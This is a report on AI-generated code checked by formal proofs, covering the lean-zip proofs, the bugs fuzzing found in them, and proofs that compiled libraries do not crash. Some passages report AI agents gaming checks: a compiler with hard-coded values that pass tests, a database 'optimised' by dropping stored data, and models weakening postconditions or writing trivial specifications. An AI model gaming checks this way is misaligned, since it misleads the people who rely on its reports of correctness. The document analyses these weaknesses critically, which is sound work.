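A program must pass all six checks. Clover accepted 45 of 60 correct textbook-sized programs (75 per cent), or 52 (87 per cent) with ten tries at each check. Sun and colleagues also made four incorrect versions of each program. All 240 met their annotations, so Dafny alone would have accepted them, but Clover accepted none. The third check rejected the most because Dafny compares the two sets of annotations exactly, whereas GPT-4 often overlooked details that appeared in only one of the two descriptions.

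In each incorrect version, however, the team left at least one of the three texts unchanged. When they weakened the annotations and the description together, the third check with ten tries caught only 30 of 60 cases, and the correct code helped to expose the others. They did not test versions in which all three texts are wrong in the same way. If a model misreads "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy of each number", its description, postcondition and code all contain the same mistake, so all six checks pass and the user gets the wrong program.

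Clover assumes that a precise description already exists, so whoever writes the description in effect approves the specification. If a model expands a short request into that description, no person approves the specification.

### Which text comes first

In *Verified Vibe Coding*, Kusper (2026) calls this failure circular validation, where one AI generates the code, tests and specification from the same prompt, so all three may contain the same mistake. His scheme has four artefacts: documentation, code, tests and a logical specification. Developers must declare which one expresses the intent and check the others against it. A person writes that artefact, and either people or AI can write the rest.

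The choice of what to write first affects which mistakes can get through. If documentation comes first, the author can use ordinary language, but any ambiguity can carry over into everything derived from it. If code comes first, as in work on old systems, a specification derived from it may treat its bugs as intended behaviour. If tests come first, they define what should happen only on the chosen inputs, and the AI has to guess the general rule. If a logical specification comes first, as in vericoding, the verifier can check the code against it directly, but somebody has to be able to write the specification.

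Kusper also wants the artefacts to come from independent sources. Separate calls to the same model only partly achieve this, because the model may misread a phrase the same way each time.

### From internet standards to verified parsers

*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024), Lahiri's example of a complete pipeline from informal prose to verified code, has a more independent check. It generates parsers, the programs that decide whether incoming data has the right format. Mistakes in parsers are a major source of security holes. Linux's parser for TCP headers, which are part of most internet traffic, contained a mistake for nearly 20 years.

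The pipeline starts from the published internet standard, which describes a format in English and diagrams. One AI agent reads the standard and passes the relevant rules to a second, which writes a specification in a small language called 3D. A third runs the tools and reports the results. The 3D compiler returns any errors for the agents to fix. An SMT solver then constructs test packets that the specification accepts or rejects, and can also find packets that two candidate specifications treat differently. Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, labels each packet as valid or invalid. The pipeline discards candidates that conflict with the labels and reports the mismatches to the agents.

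Once a specification passes, the EverParse tool turns it into C code that provably accepts exactly the messages the specification allows. The AI never writes the C, so the remaining risk is that the specification misdescribes the message format. For example, network protocols usually send the most significant byte of a number first, and an author who forgets to state this in the 3D specification gets a fully verified parser for the wrong format.

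Fakhoury and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce specifications for 20 formats. In 11 cases, the pipeline found rules in the standards that Wireshark does not enforce. The team also had handwritten specifications for seven formats, three of which were wrong. In two other cases, the generated specification agreed with Wireshark but lacked a necessary constraint.

The main experiment therefore used Wireshark to decide which specifications to accept, although the team warns against blindly matching an old program. They intend people to use the tools to refine a specification and build up a set of tests. The method also depends on 3D being small enough for a solver to analyse, unlike general-purpose languages.

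### Forge: three verifiers in a loop

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, have an AI model write Java rather than Dafny or Lean, because companies that build safety-critical systems cannot easily switch to those languages. Their pipeline, Forge, extracts formal models from the Java code and checks them.

Claude Opus 4.8 receives a list of requirements and writes the program in a restricted style of Java. Forge checks that the program compiles and that every requirement has code labelled as implementing it. It then converts the Java into inputs for three verifiers. Dafny checks each move between operating modes against a precondition and a postcondition. FDR4, a model checker, looks for endless internal loops and for deadlocks, in which the program can accept no further event. Isabelle proves that every mode has an operation available and that certain invariants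 hold. If a check fails, Forge turns the result into an instruction about the Java code, such as to add a way out of a particular mode, and Claude revises the program.

All 15 runs, five on each of three robot controllers, ended up passing every check. Twelve runs took two iterations and the other three took three. The programs were small, with 221, 613 and 618 lines of Java and between 23 and 81 requirements. None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed, but this comparison partly reflects how well the model knew Forge's conventions. Eleven of the 30 programs did not compile, and another ten used the word "clock", which clashed with a reserved word in the formal tools.

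"Fully verified" code can also be wrong, because Forge derives the preconditions and postconditions from the generated Java. A mistake in the Java can therefore become part of its own specification. Suppose a robot must turn when an obstacle is within a certain distance, and the model writes the wrong distance. The formal models will contain the same wrong distance, and all three verifiers can still accept them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their check against the requirements finds missing code but not incorrect code. A separate audit rejects trivial obligations, such as a condition that is always "true", but it would not detect a wrong distance.

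The researchers wrote the requirements themselves. Nobody approves the formal specification, because Forge is designed partly so that developers never have to read it. The conversion from Java is also unproved, so it is part of the trusted base. Wei and colleagues present the results as evidence for an engineer to review, not as certification.

### Do error messages help?

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the verifiers' feedback mattered. In 15 further runs, the AI saw errors from compiling the code and extracting models from it, but no feedback from the verifiers. Every run ended with a program that failed at least one verifier. However, these runs stopped as soon as the visible checks passed. The experiment therefore shows that the AI needed to be told that something had failed, but not whether a detailed message helps more than a bare "rejected".

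Other evidence is mixed. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that a repair loop verified 56.4 per cent of competition-style programming tasks, compared with 11.6 per cent when GPT-5.5 answered directly. The loop can make many attempts at a task, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. *AlgoVeri* controls for this by giving repair and fresh attempts the same total amount of generated text. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, repair was not significantly better in Dafny, Verus or Lean, and 15 rounds of repair often did worse than starting again.

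*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also found few successful repairs. In one set of runs, 256 produced a verified Dafny program, 242 of them on the first attempt. After an error message, the model often made trivial edits instead of fixing the proof.

The form of the message may explain some of the difference. The repair prompt in *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) contains Dafny's output and an instruction to write the whole program again. According to *SkillForge* (2026), rewriting everything often introduces new errors while fixing old ones. Its system sorts failures into four categories and limits the model to small edits at the point of failure. Forge likewise identifies which part of the Java code the model should change, although it also used a stronger model than the *AlgoVeri* experiment and had only small programs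 to repair.

When the model also wrote the specification, it may "repair" a failure by weakening a postcondition. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* reports a manual review of every verified program to check whether its postconditions captured the whole problem.

### Programs that are only partly proved

*VCG*, from the company Emergence AI, describes a pipeline that turns a plain-language request into a Python package and labels any code that remains unproved. AI agents divide the request into components, then write a specification, tests, code and a proof for each. If Dafny accepts a component, the pipeline converts the proved code into Python. Otherwise a model writes that component directly in Python, and the program issues a warning when it runs. A file in the package lists which components have proofs.

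Before launch, the company found that about 27 per cent of the components Dafny accepted had postconditions that referred to nothing defined in their specifications. The proofs were valid but established next to nothing about the task. VCG now rejects such postconditions, and all 6,169 proved components in the evaluation pass this check. Passing shows only that the postcondition refers to the specification, not that the specification is faithful to the request.

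VCG, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, scored 14 to 16 percentage points lower on three sets of programming tests than the same model did when it wrote Python from a single prompt. Emergence AI attributes the gap mainly to specifications that drift from the request, and adds that the plain model may have memorised some of the test problems. On the largest set, LiveCodeBench, only about 3 per cent of all samples gave a wrong answer, while 12 per cent crashed and 10 per cent ran out of time, which suggests further causes. A bad specification can also contribute to crashes and timeouts, for example by excluding an input that the tests use or by omitting a speed requirement, but the published figures do not show how often this happened.

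An AI agent writes VCG's specifications, and no step in the process Emergence AI describes has a person approve them. The company tried using a vote across several drafts to decide the right behaviour, but dropped this because it lowered test scores.

*Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the developer plain-language comments to read. The system writes a C program from a request, along with assertions about what should be true at particular lines. A model checker tests these assertions on a reduced version of the program in which each loop runs only a limited number of times. The system turns the assertions that hold into comments, each marked with the loop limit and any unproved assumptions it depends on. The developer then judges whether the comments match the request.

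Their bubble sort example shows how much this leaves to the reader. One of the two properties shown is again only that the array ends up in order, and the other is that a counter equals the number of swaps. For the second, the program copies a variable's value into the counter and asserts on the next line that the two are equal. That assertion would hold even if the program had counted the swaps wrongly.

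### Keeping track of accumulated demands

People who vibe code usually ask for a feature, try it, and ask for changes, perhaps for weeks. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, argue that models handle this badly because they follow the latest instruction even when it conflicts with an earlier one. For example, someone might ask for a shop website that lets guests buy without an account, and later ask for every order to belong to a registered customer.

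Mitchell and Shaaban propose a "side-car", a system that runs alongside the coding assistant. It would turn each demand into a formal specification, keep the specifications as the project grows, and check the code against them after changes, using whichever suitable tool uses the fewest resources. It would show the user each specification in plain language and explain its effects. The user could approve the specification, reject it or ask for a change, and settle conflicts by choosing which demands to keep. Contradictions are a promising target because a solver can sometimes find them without information about what the user meant, though it cannot determine which demand the user would give up.

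The prototype does much less. It works with Claude Code on programs in TypeScript, a language for web applications, and looks for four patterns that often lead to mistakes. In one example, a model adds the statuses "shipped" and "cancelled" to an online shop. But the function that displays an order has no case for "shipped", and the function that processes orders has none for "cancelled", so a customer could see an order marked as cancelled that nobody has cancelled. The side-car adds a guard that makes compilation fail until the program handles every status. It uses only the compiler and simple checks of the program text, and does not yet detect contradictions between requests.

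The proposal also suggests that several models could together choose the specifications. This is close to the vote that Emergence AI tried and dropped.

### Leanstral: cheap proofs and guessed intentions

The French company Mistral AI offers downloadable models trained to write Lean proofs. Its *Leanstral* (2026), which announced the first version in March, promises "trustworthy vibe-coding", in which people dictate what they want and the AI proves that its code meets strict specifications. The published tests mostly measure how well the models write proofs. On tasks from a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, Leanstral scored 21.9 for $18, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 for $1,650. According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), the July version reached 43.2 with eight attempts at each task, at one-seventh of Opus's cost. These results support Kleppmann's forecast that proofs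 will become cheap, but the tests start from mathematical statements, so they do not show whether a model can interpret a request for software correctly.

Mistral AI also reports a proof about running time, which many specifications leave out. Leanstral 1.5 analyzed an existing implementation of AVL trees, a data structure that rebalances itself as entries are added and removed. It proved that the time to insert or delete an entry grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. For insertion, it proved a limit of 48 steps per level of the tree, plus a constant. The work used over 2.7 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

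In another experiment, a tool called Aeneas translated existing Rust programs into Lean, and Leanstral 1.5 inferred from the code what the programs were meant to do and wrote properties they ought to satisfy. The model made up to four attempts to prove each property and, if these failed, up to four to disprove it. Across 57 repositories, this flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven pointed to real bugs, five of which nobody had reported on GitHub. One bug was in a function that decodes numbers, which overflowed when it added 1 to the largest possible 64-bit value.

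The other 36 violations were false alarms. In many cases, the model had probably written a property that the program's developers never intended. Nobody approved the properties beforehand, so people had to sort the real bugs from the false alarms afterwards. Properties that were too weak would have raised no alarm.

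## lean-zip: a compression library proved correct, and the bugs its proofs did not cover

Some programs, such as compression libraries, have a requirement that needs little interpretation. Decompressing a compressed file must return exactly the original file. In early 2026, AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip in Lean and proved that it meets this requirement. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean (the Lean FRO), led the project.

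lean-zip is compatible with zlib, a C library that countless other programs contain. The method at the core of zlib, DEFLATE, replaces repeated stretches of data with references to an earlier copy and gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. The zlib and gzip formats add a header and a checksum, a number that helps to detect damaged data.

### How the agents built it

Morrison used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, with no special training or tools for writing proofs. According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, who created Lean, the work had four steps:

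1. The AI wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE.
2. This version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. The AI proved theorems about it.
4. Work began on a faster version, with a proof that it behaves in the same way as the readable one. This step was still under way in February 2026.

De Moura says the result took "minimal human guidance", but he does not specify who chose the theorems. In his general description of the workflow, a designer states a property and the AI turns it into a formal statement. At least one detail of the main theorem, a limit on the size of the data, came from the AI.

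Ten agents worked on lean-zip, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! blog post about testing the library. De Moura does not say how long the work took or how many lines of code it produced. For scale, his slides *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describe another project, Radix, in which ten agents built a small programming language in one weekend. They produced about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 theorems, and he wrote none of the code.

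### The round-trip theorem

The main theorem of lean-zip is

∀ data, level: size(data) < 2^30 → decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)

Compressing any data under 2^30 bytes (one gigabyte) and then decompressing the result returns the original. This holds at every compression level, a setting that trades speed against size.

The size limit comes from the proof and isn't needed for compression. To prove that a recursive function stops, programmers often give it "fuel", a counter that falls at each step and ends the run when it reaches zero. The AI chose a size limit small enough to prove that the fuel never runs out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The program may work on larger files, but the theorem does not cover them.

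The theorem also holds for a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged, so it requires neither compression nor the standard file format. It is too weak, like the specification "ys is in order" for a sorting function.

Adding a requirement that the output be shorter than the input would make the specification too strong. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, so at least two inputs would produce the same output, and no decompressor could restore both. A specification could instead limit how much longer the output may be than the input, or require the output to be no longer than that of some reference compressor.

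The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip compressed itself. If the decompressor receives a damaged file or one built by an attacker, the theorem does not rule out that it returns nonsense or uses up all the computer's memory. This is a serious gap because programs such as web browsers constantly decompress data from strangers.

### Theorems about the file format

De Moura reports matching round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE and gzip, and these theorems have the same weakness. Theorems about individual bits provide the connection to the format. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, an instruction file for AI agents that appears to come from the project, explains how the theorems fit together.

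For each compression method, one theorem describes the encoder's output as a sequence of bits followed by fewer than eight bits of padding to complete the last byte. A simple decoder reads these bits according to the rules of DEFLATE. Another theorem shows that extra bits after the compressed data do not change what the decoder returns, which matters because zlib and gzip put a checksum there. Together, the theorems show that the decoder recovers the original data from the encoder's bits and leaves only the padding unread.

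A compressor that returns its input unchanged fails this stricter specification, because most data is not valid DEFLATE. But a compressor can still pass without making anything smaller. DEFLATE allows "stored" blocks, which contain the original bytes unchanged, and the instruction file uses them for level 0. If a compressor used them at every level, its output would be valid and would decompress to the original data.

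As with 3DGen's parsers, the theorems also depend on a correct translation of the published standard. If the AI used the wrong bit order in both the encoder and the decoder, every round trip would succeed, but no other program could open the files. The tests from zlib could reveal this error, so part of the evidence that lean-zip follows the standard comes from ordinary tests.

People had already done this work by hand, but in lean-zip a general-purpose AI did most of it. Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, wrote a mathematical specification of DEFLATE because they found parts of the standard unclear. Coq is a proof assistant now called Rocq. Senjak (2018) described a compressor with a proof that decompression reverses it, the first to his knowledge, but he considered the tested formalisation of the standard the main contribution.

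Anyone who uses the library also has to check which code their program runs. In March 2026, kim-em's documentation for *lean-zip* described it as Lean bindings for zlib and another C library, with support for ZIP and tar archives. Bindings let a Lean program call C code, which the theorems do not cover.

### An AI agent tries to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, mostly by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. The author first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, worried that Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The author also removed the C bindings, leaving only Lean code.

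Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They started from 359 sample files and tested compression, two kinds of decompression, and the extraction of ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives. Claude also wrote 48 files modelled on known security holes in zlib, and used tools that detect invalid memory access. In 105,823,818 executions, four inputs caused crashes. In the verified code, the tools found no memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array or using memory the program had already released.

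This result is impressive because zlib has a long history of such errors, but the round-trip theorem explains only part of it. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it. To read an element of an array, for example, the programmer must prove that the position exists or let the program check it at run time. An unproved Lean version of zlib would probably have done well in this test too. The theorem rules out a different failure, where the program returns the wrong data without reporting an error, which the memory tools in the test cannot detect.

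AI is also making such tests faster to set up for ordinary C code. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's models took a day to set up a fuzzing campaign against zlib. The campaign was part of a joint effort to find and fix bugs in more than 30 open-source projects.

### How a huge number became 23

The more serious of the two bugs was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that handles memory and files for every compiled Lean program. A ZIP file only 156 bytes long could trigger it, as follows:

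1. A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. The attacker sets this size to 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits.
2. lean-zip's archive parser passes the number to the runtime as the number of bytes to read.
3. The runtime calculates how much memory to reserve. A byte array needs 24 bytes for its own header, plus one for each byte of data. But 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so 24 + (2^64 − 1) comes out as 23.
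4. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes, which is too little even for the header.
5. It then reads up to 2^64 − 1 bytes from the file into that space. The data runs past the end and overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

This is a heap buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then. A five-line Lean program could trigger it without lean-zip, and the runtime function that supplies random bytes contained the same mistake.

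On 14 April, Lean's developers released a fix, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026). The calculation now produces an out-of-memory error when the sum is too large. They added similar checks to related code, so that any future overflow of this kind crashes the program instead of corrupting its memory. They also released the same fix for an older series of Lean versions that day, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026).

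This bug came from a false assumption in the trusted base. In a Lean proof, whole numbers have no upper limit, so 24 + n is always larger than n. A compiled program behaves as the proof predicts only if the runtime preserves such facts, and here it did not. Unlike the two bugs of July 2026, this one was not in the kernel that checks proofs, so it gave no reason to doubt that the round-trip theorem follows from its definitions. But people run the compiled program, and a runtime bug can still leave it open to attack.

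### A parser without theorems

The second bug was in lean-zip itself. If a ZIP file gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the sum in step 3 still fits in 64 bits. The runtime then tries to reserve that much memory, and the program crashes. Anyone could use such a file to bring down a service that unpacks archives for its users (a denial-of-service attack). The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the file's actual size.

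Here the cause was a missing specification. Archive.lean, which contains the archive parser, had no theorems even before the author removed those in the rest of the library. A suitable postcondition would have been that the parser never requests more bytes than the archive contains. Trying to prove this would have exposed the missing check. A parser that satisfied it would also have blocked the attack on the runtime through ZIP files, because a 156-byte archive could no longer lead to a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes.

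A round-trip theorem for archives would not have helped, because it would only require lean-zip to extract the archives it creates, and those have correct sizes. To cover attacks, a specification has to apply to every possible file.

A smaller project shows that such specifications are feasible. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format, written in Lean by a programmer inspired by lean-zip. The decompressor decodes data with a table in which each entry determines which positions can come next. Language models proved that the next position always lies inside the table, whatever bits the decoder reads, even if the file is malicious. Several models could prove this and three other properties of the table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

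The lean-zip documentation lists two further weaknesses that a round-trip theorem would not reveal. While the library extracts an archive, another user of the same computer could replace a folder with a link and redirect the files elsewhere. When the library decompresses data piece by piece, it sets no limit on the total output, so a small file could expand until it fills the disk.

The write-up of the fuzzing test compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in the unverified part that first reads the program.

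### The case for a verified software stack

De Moura sees lean-zip as a first step towards rebuilding the foundations of modern software with proofs. He argues that AI now produces code faster than people can review it, and that tests are a poor substitute because an AI can write code that fits the tests and little else. He cites a C compiler that AI agents built for Anthropic in two weeks, which contains values hard-coded to make the tests pass. He concludes that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers every input.

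He wants open-source replacements, each with public proofs, for cryptography, basic libraries, storage systems such as SQLite, parsers, network protocols, compilers and runtimes. In June 2026, Lean FRO (2026) described a large project in this direction, Signal Shot, which aims to verify the Signal messaging app's protocol and the Rust code that implements it.

The fuzzing test gives this plan some support, because the two bugs were in an unverified parser and an unverified runtime, and de Moura's list includes both kinds of software. But the test also shows that much of the stack must be verified before a proved program is safe to use. Lean's own runtime is unverified C++, so a bug there can undermine every program built on it. Work on the proof checkers is further along. In October, de Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean had two verified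 checkers and a third on the way.

Specification hacking is an exception to de Moura's claim that a proof cannot be gamed. An agent could submit a compressor that returns its input unchanged. De Moura accepts in his slides that a person still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what they meant. This takes a minute for lean-zip's main theorem, but it takes longer to notice what the theorem leaves out.

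He also argues that verified components fit together safely, because each has a proof against a shared specification. This works only if the specification includes everything that one component needs from another. lean-zip's parser relied on the runtime to handle a memory request of any size, but the runtime was safe only if every request stayed well below 2^64. No specification included either condition, so proofs of both components would have missed the conflict unless somebody had thought to specify memory limits.

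De Moura concludes that the main obstacle is now the quality of the verification platform, not the ability of AI. He is Lean's chief architect and so has an interest in this view. He acknowledges that zlib, a step-by-step algorithm with a clear standard, is an easy case and much simpler than a database or a system spread over many computers.

### Letting agents optimise the code

Proofs could also make software faster. Engineers often avoid ambitious optimisations because a subtle mistake might go unnoticed for years. If a proof checker rejects every change that breaks the program, an AI agent can try hundreds of optimisations without a person reviewing each one.

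De Moura's preferred specification for this is a slow program that is obviously correct. The theorem to prove is then

∀ x: fast(x) = simple(x)

In one demonstration, he wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every element of a tree. An AI wrote a more efficient version and proved that the two always give the same result, in 70 lines altogether.

The instruction file for DEFLATE proofs contains a theorem of this form about an optimised search for repeated data. It is much stronger than the round-trip theorem because it determines the whole output. An agent cannot speed up the search by finding fewer repetitions, since the output would change. However, the theorem also rules out a better search that finds more of them. To allow such a search, the project has to rely on the round-trip theorem instead, and somebody must then measure whether the compressed files are still small.

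In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes how agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip, rechecking the proof after each change. In one benchmark, the library compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust. Other highly optimised libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory. Lorica contrasts this with an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that still passed every test. The round-trip theorem would rule out the equivalent change in lean-zip, because decompression could not restore the discarded data.

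The Zstandard project had more trouble with speed. Its decompressor was ten times slower than the standard command-line program, and the models had to rewrite part of the code to make their proofs work. The project's author also tried to have AI write fast machine-level code and prove it equivalent to the Lean functions. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several models could extend the method to larger ones.

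## Proofs about existing software: 123 libraries and CPython

AI agents wrote lean-zip as a new program in a language built for proofs, but most of the software that people rely on is older and was written in languages such as C without any formal specification. In autumn 2026 two projects used AI to prove things about this kind of software. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries does not crash, a property that almost every program should have. David Andrews and Chao Zhang instead had AI agents rewrite parts of CPython, which runs almost all Python code, in Lean and prove statements about the rewritten functions. Anthropic's theorems apply to the instructions that a processor executes, but most of them don't establish whether the output is right. Andrews and Zhang's theorems can describe the output in detail, but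 they apply to the Lean versions of the functions, not to CPython itself.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

A fuzzer can't run a library directly, because a library is a collection of functions for other programs to use. Developers therefore write a short piece of code, called a fuzz test, that takes a block of bytes and passes it to one of the library's functions. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, the fuzz test might pass the bytes to the parser and then release the memory the parser used. The fuzzer calls this code repeatedly with different bytes and records any crash. OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google runs for open-source projects, has many of these tests.

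A fuzz test already contains most of a specification, since it fixes which function to call and accepts any bytes as input. Only the claim about the result is missing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the project supplied it. In simplified form, the theorem for each test is

∀ input: size(input) < 64 MB → run(program, input) exits normally

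A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false. Claude proved theorems of this form for 239 fuzz tests, or entry points, across the 123 libraries.

No amount of testing could cover the same inputs, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. In 19 hours, the fuzzers ran lean-zip about 106 million times, a nine-digit number.

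The people who wrote the fuzz tests therefore wrote most of the specification, without having a proof in mind. The rest is the requirement that a library should not crash. Hardly anyone would dispute that, so there is little room for misunderstanding between the person who wants the program and whoever writes the formal statement. The choice of tests still limits what the theorems cover. There is no theorem about a function that no fuzz test calls, and an application may call a function with settings that the test never uses.

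### Why the proofs concern compiled code

A compiler translates C into machine instructions. Anthropic and Theorem proved their theorems about these instructions, for an open processor design called RISC-V. The proofs need a formal model of the machine that describes the processor's registers, the contents of memory and the position of the next instruction, with a rule for how each instruction changes them. An "add" instruction, for example, puts the sum of two registers into a third, and wraps around if the sum is too large. A "load" copies a value from memory, and the proof has to show that the program may read from that address. The model also has to include the Linux process, because Linux starts the program, delivers its input and gives it memory.

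Claude then had to show that no sequence of steps permitted by these rules ends in a crash. A loop that runs once per byte of input could repeat millions of times, so the proof needs an invariant, as the proof of Hoare's division program did. A typical invariant would be that the reading position never passes the end of the input.

Working at this level removes the compiler from the trusted base, since a compiler mistake would show up in the instructions. It also avoids modelling C, whose rules are more complicated than a processor's. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives both reasons for a similar project and adds that the method works for any compiler or programming language. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on Anthropic's project,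 the practical benefit is that nobody has to rewrite existing code in a language that supports verification.

The proofs are very long, at about 180 million lines of Rocq according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. seL4 had about 27 lines of proof per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so it had fewer lines of proof per instruction.

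The seL4 proof starts from the C code, while a proof about a compiled program also has to deal with every function the program takes from the standard C library. But seL4's developers proved that their kernel meets its specification, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

People don't need to read the 180 million lines of proof, because Rocq's kernel checks them. They do need to read the theorem and the model of the machine, but both are much shorter, and all 239 theorems can share one model. However, each proof applies to only one compiled file, so if a new version of the compiler produces different instructions, somebody has to prove the theorem again.

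### What the proofs found, and what they leave out

If some input crashes a program, the theorem is false, and trying to prove it can lead to the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files. That bug is now listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-56132. Anthropic adds that some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years, even though Google's service was already fuzzing these libraries.

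The fixes may help more people than the theorems do, because a fix to the C code carries over to every processor. The model covers only RISC-V and excludes dynamic linking, where a program loads shared libraries when it starts instead of carrying its own copy. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage that Leip quotes, so the compiled files with proofs are mostly not the ones in use. The model also covers only single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, so it excludes bugs that depend on the timing of several threads.

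More fundamentally, "does not crash" is a generic property. A JSON parser that ignores its input and always reports an empty document would satisfy the theorem, much as a function that always returns an empty list satisfies "ys is in order". The specification is far too weak to describe what a JSON parser should do, but it describes quite well what an attacker must not be able to do with a malformed file, because crashes and memory errors cause many of the worst security holes.

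Assertions can make the theorem stronger. Suppose the fuzz test for a compression library compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that this matches the original input. The theorem that no assertion fails then includes the round-trip property that lean-zip's agents proved. What the theorem establishes about a library's output therefore depends on what the fuzz test checks.

### Two proofs that the output is right

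The project also produced two results about what programs compute. In one, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. A parser that never crashes but returns the wrong bytes would fail this specification. These proofs cover C code that people already run, unlike lean-zip's, which cover a new implementation.

As with 3DGen and lean-zip, a mistake in translating the English standard would carry over into the proof. But a published standard gives reviewers a fixed text to compare with the formal version, which they don't have when the source is a one-line request.

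For the other result, AI wrote a new interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and proved in Verus that it follows a formal description of CPython's behavior. There was no adequate standard to translate into that description. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has a reference manual but no precise written definition, so in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. The formal description is therefore partly a guess about how CPython behaves, and the natural way to check it is to run CPython.

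Anthropic and Theorem ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the rest (about 850 programs) were known edge cases. The new interpreter's Rust code provably follows the formal specification, so these runs test how well the specification describes CPython, though only on a sample of programs.

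Random testing can easily miss a bug that only rare inputs trigger. If one program in a hundred million triggers it, 1.7 million random programs have less than a 2 per cent chance of including one. A proof also covers these rare inputs, because a single counterexample makes the theorem false, but it can expose only bugs that contradict the specification. If the specification misdescribes CPython and the interpreter contains the matching mistake, the proof still succeeds, and only a comparison with CPython can expose the error.

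### The same idea on ordinary processors

Leip describes an attempt to bring proofs about compiled code closer to the computers people use. In mid-September 2026, the security companies Zellic and V12 started building a model in Lean of programs that run under Linux on 64-bit x86 processors. They use AI models guided by human experts.

The x86 instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V's, and so is the software around it. Anthropic's programs used musl, a small version of the standard C library. Most Linux systems use glibc, which runs a long start-up routine before "main", where the programmer's own code begins. On x86 with glibc, a plain C program tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before "main" as it does on RISC-V with musl.

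One function that glibc calls on the way is strcmp, which compares two pieces of text. Musl's RISC-V version has 14 instructions, four of them jumps. On the processor that Zellic and V12 chose, glibc uses a version hand-optimised for speed, with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. A proof has to follow both outcomes of each conditional jump, so this optimisation makes verification considerably harder.

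In October, the team released a proof about a complete run of one glibc program, from when Linux starts it to when it exits, including its memory use, input and output. They believe it is the first such proof. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches "main" ends in a specified way. It does not rule out a run crashing or getting stuck during start-up, but it restricts what the program may write before that happens.

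This exception weakens the specification, since a program that always crashed during start-up would satisfy it. A single successful test run rules this out by showing that the program can reach "main". The theorem also assumes, among other things, that the processor is the one in the team's test system, that Linux never rejects certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Like Anthropic's, the model covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs.

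### When an AI writes the model

Machine code is poorly suited to reasoning about a design. Checking whether ten servers can ever disagree about who is in charge requires a description of the servers and their messages, not of processor registers. AI can now write such descriptions quickly by reading the source code, but a proof about a description applies only to that description, not to the program itself.

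In Boris Cherny's experiment with the Claude Agent SDK, Opus 5.5 read the code and described it in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+. The 16 fixes dealt with ordinary bugs and race conditions, which are errors that occur only when operations run in an unlucky order. Ordinary tests often miss race conditions because the order varies from run to run.

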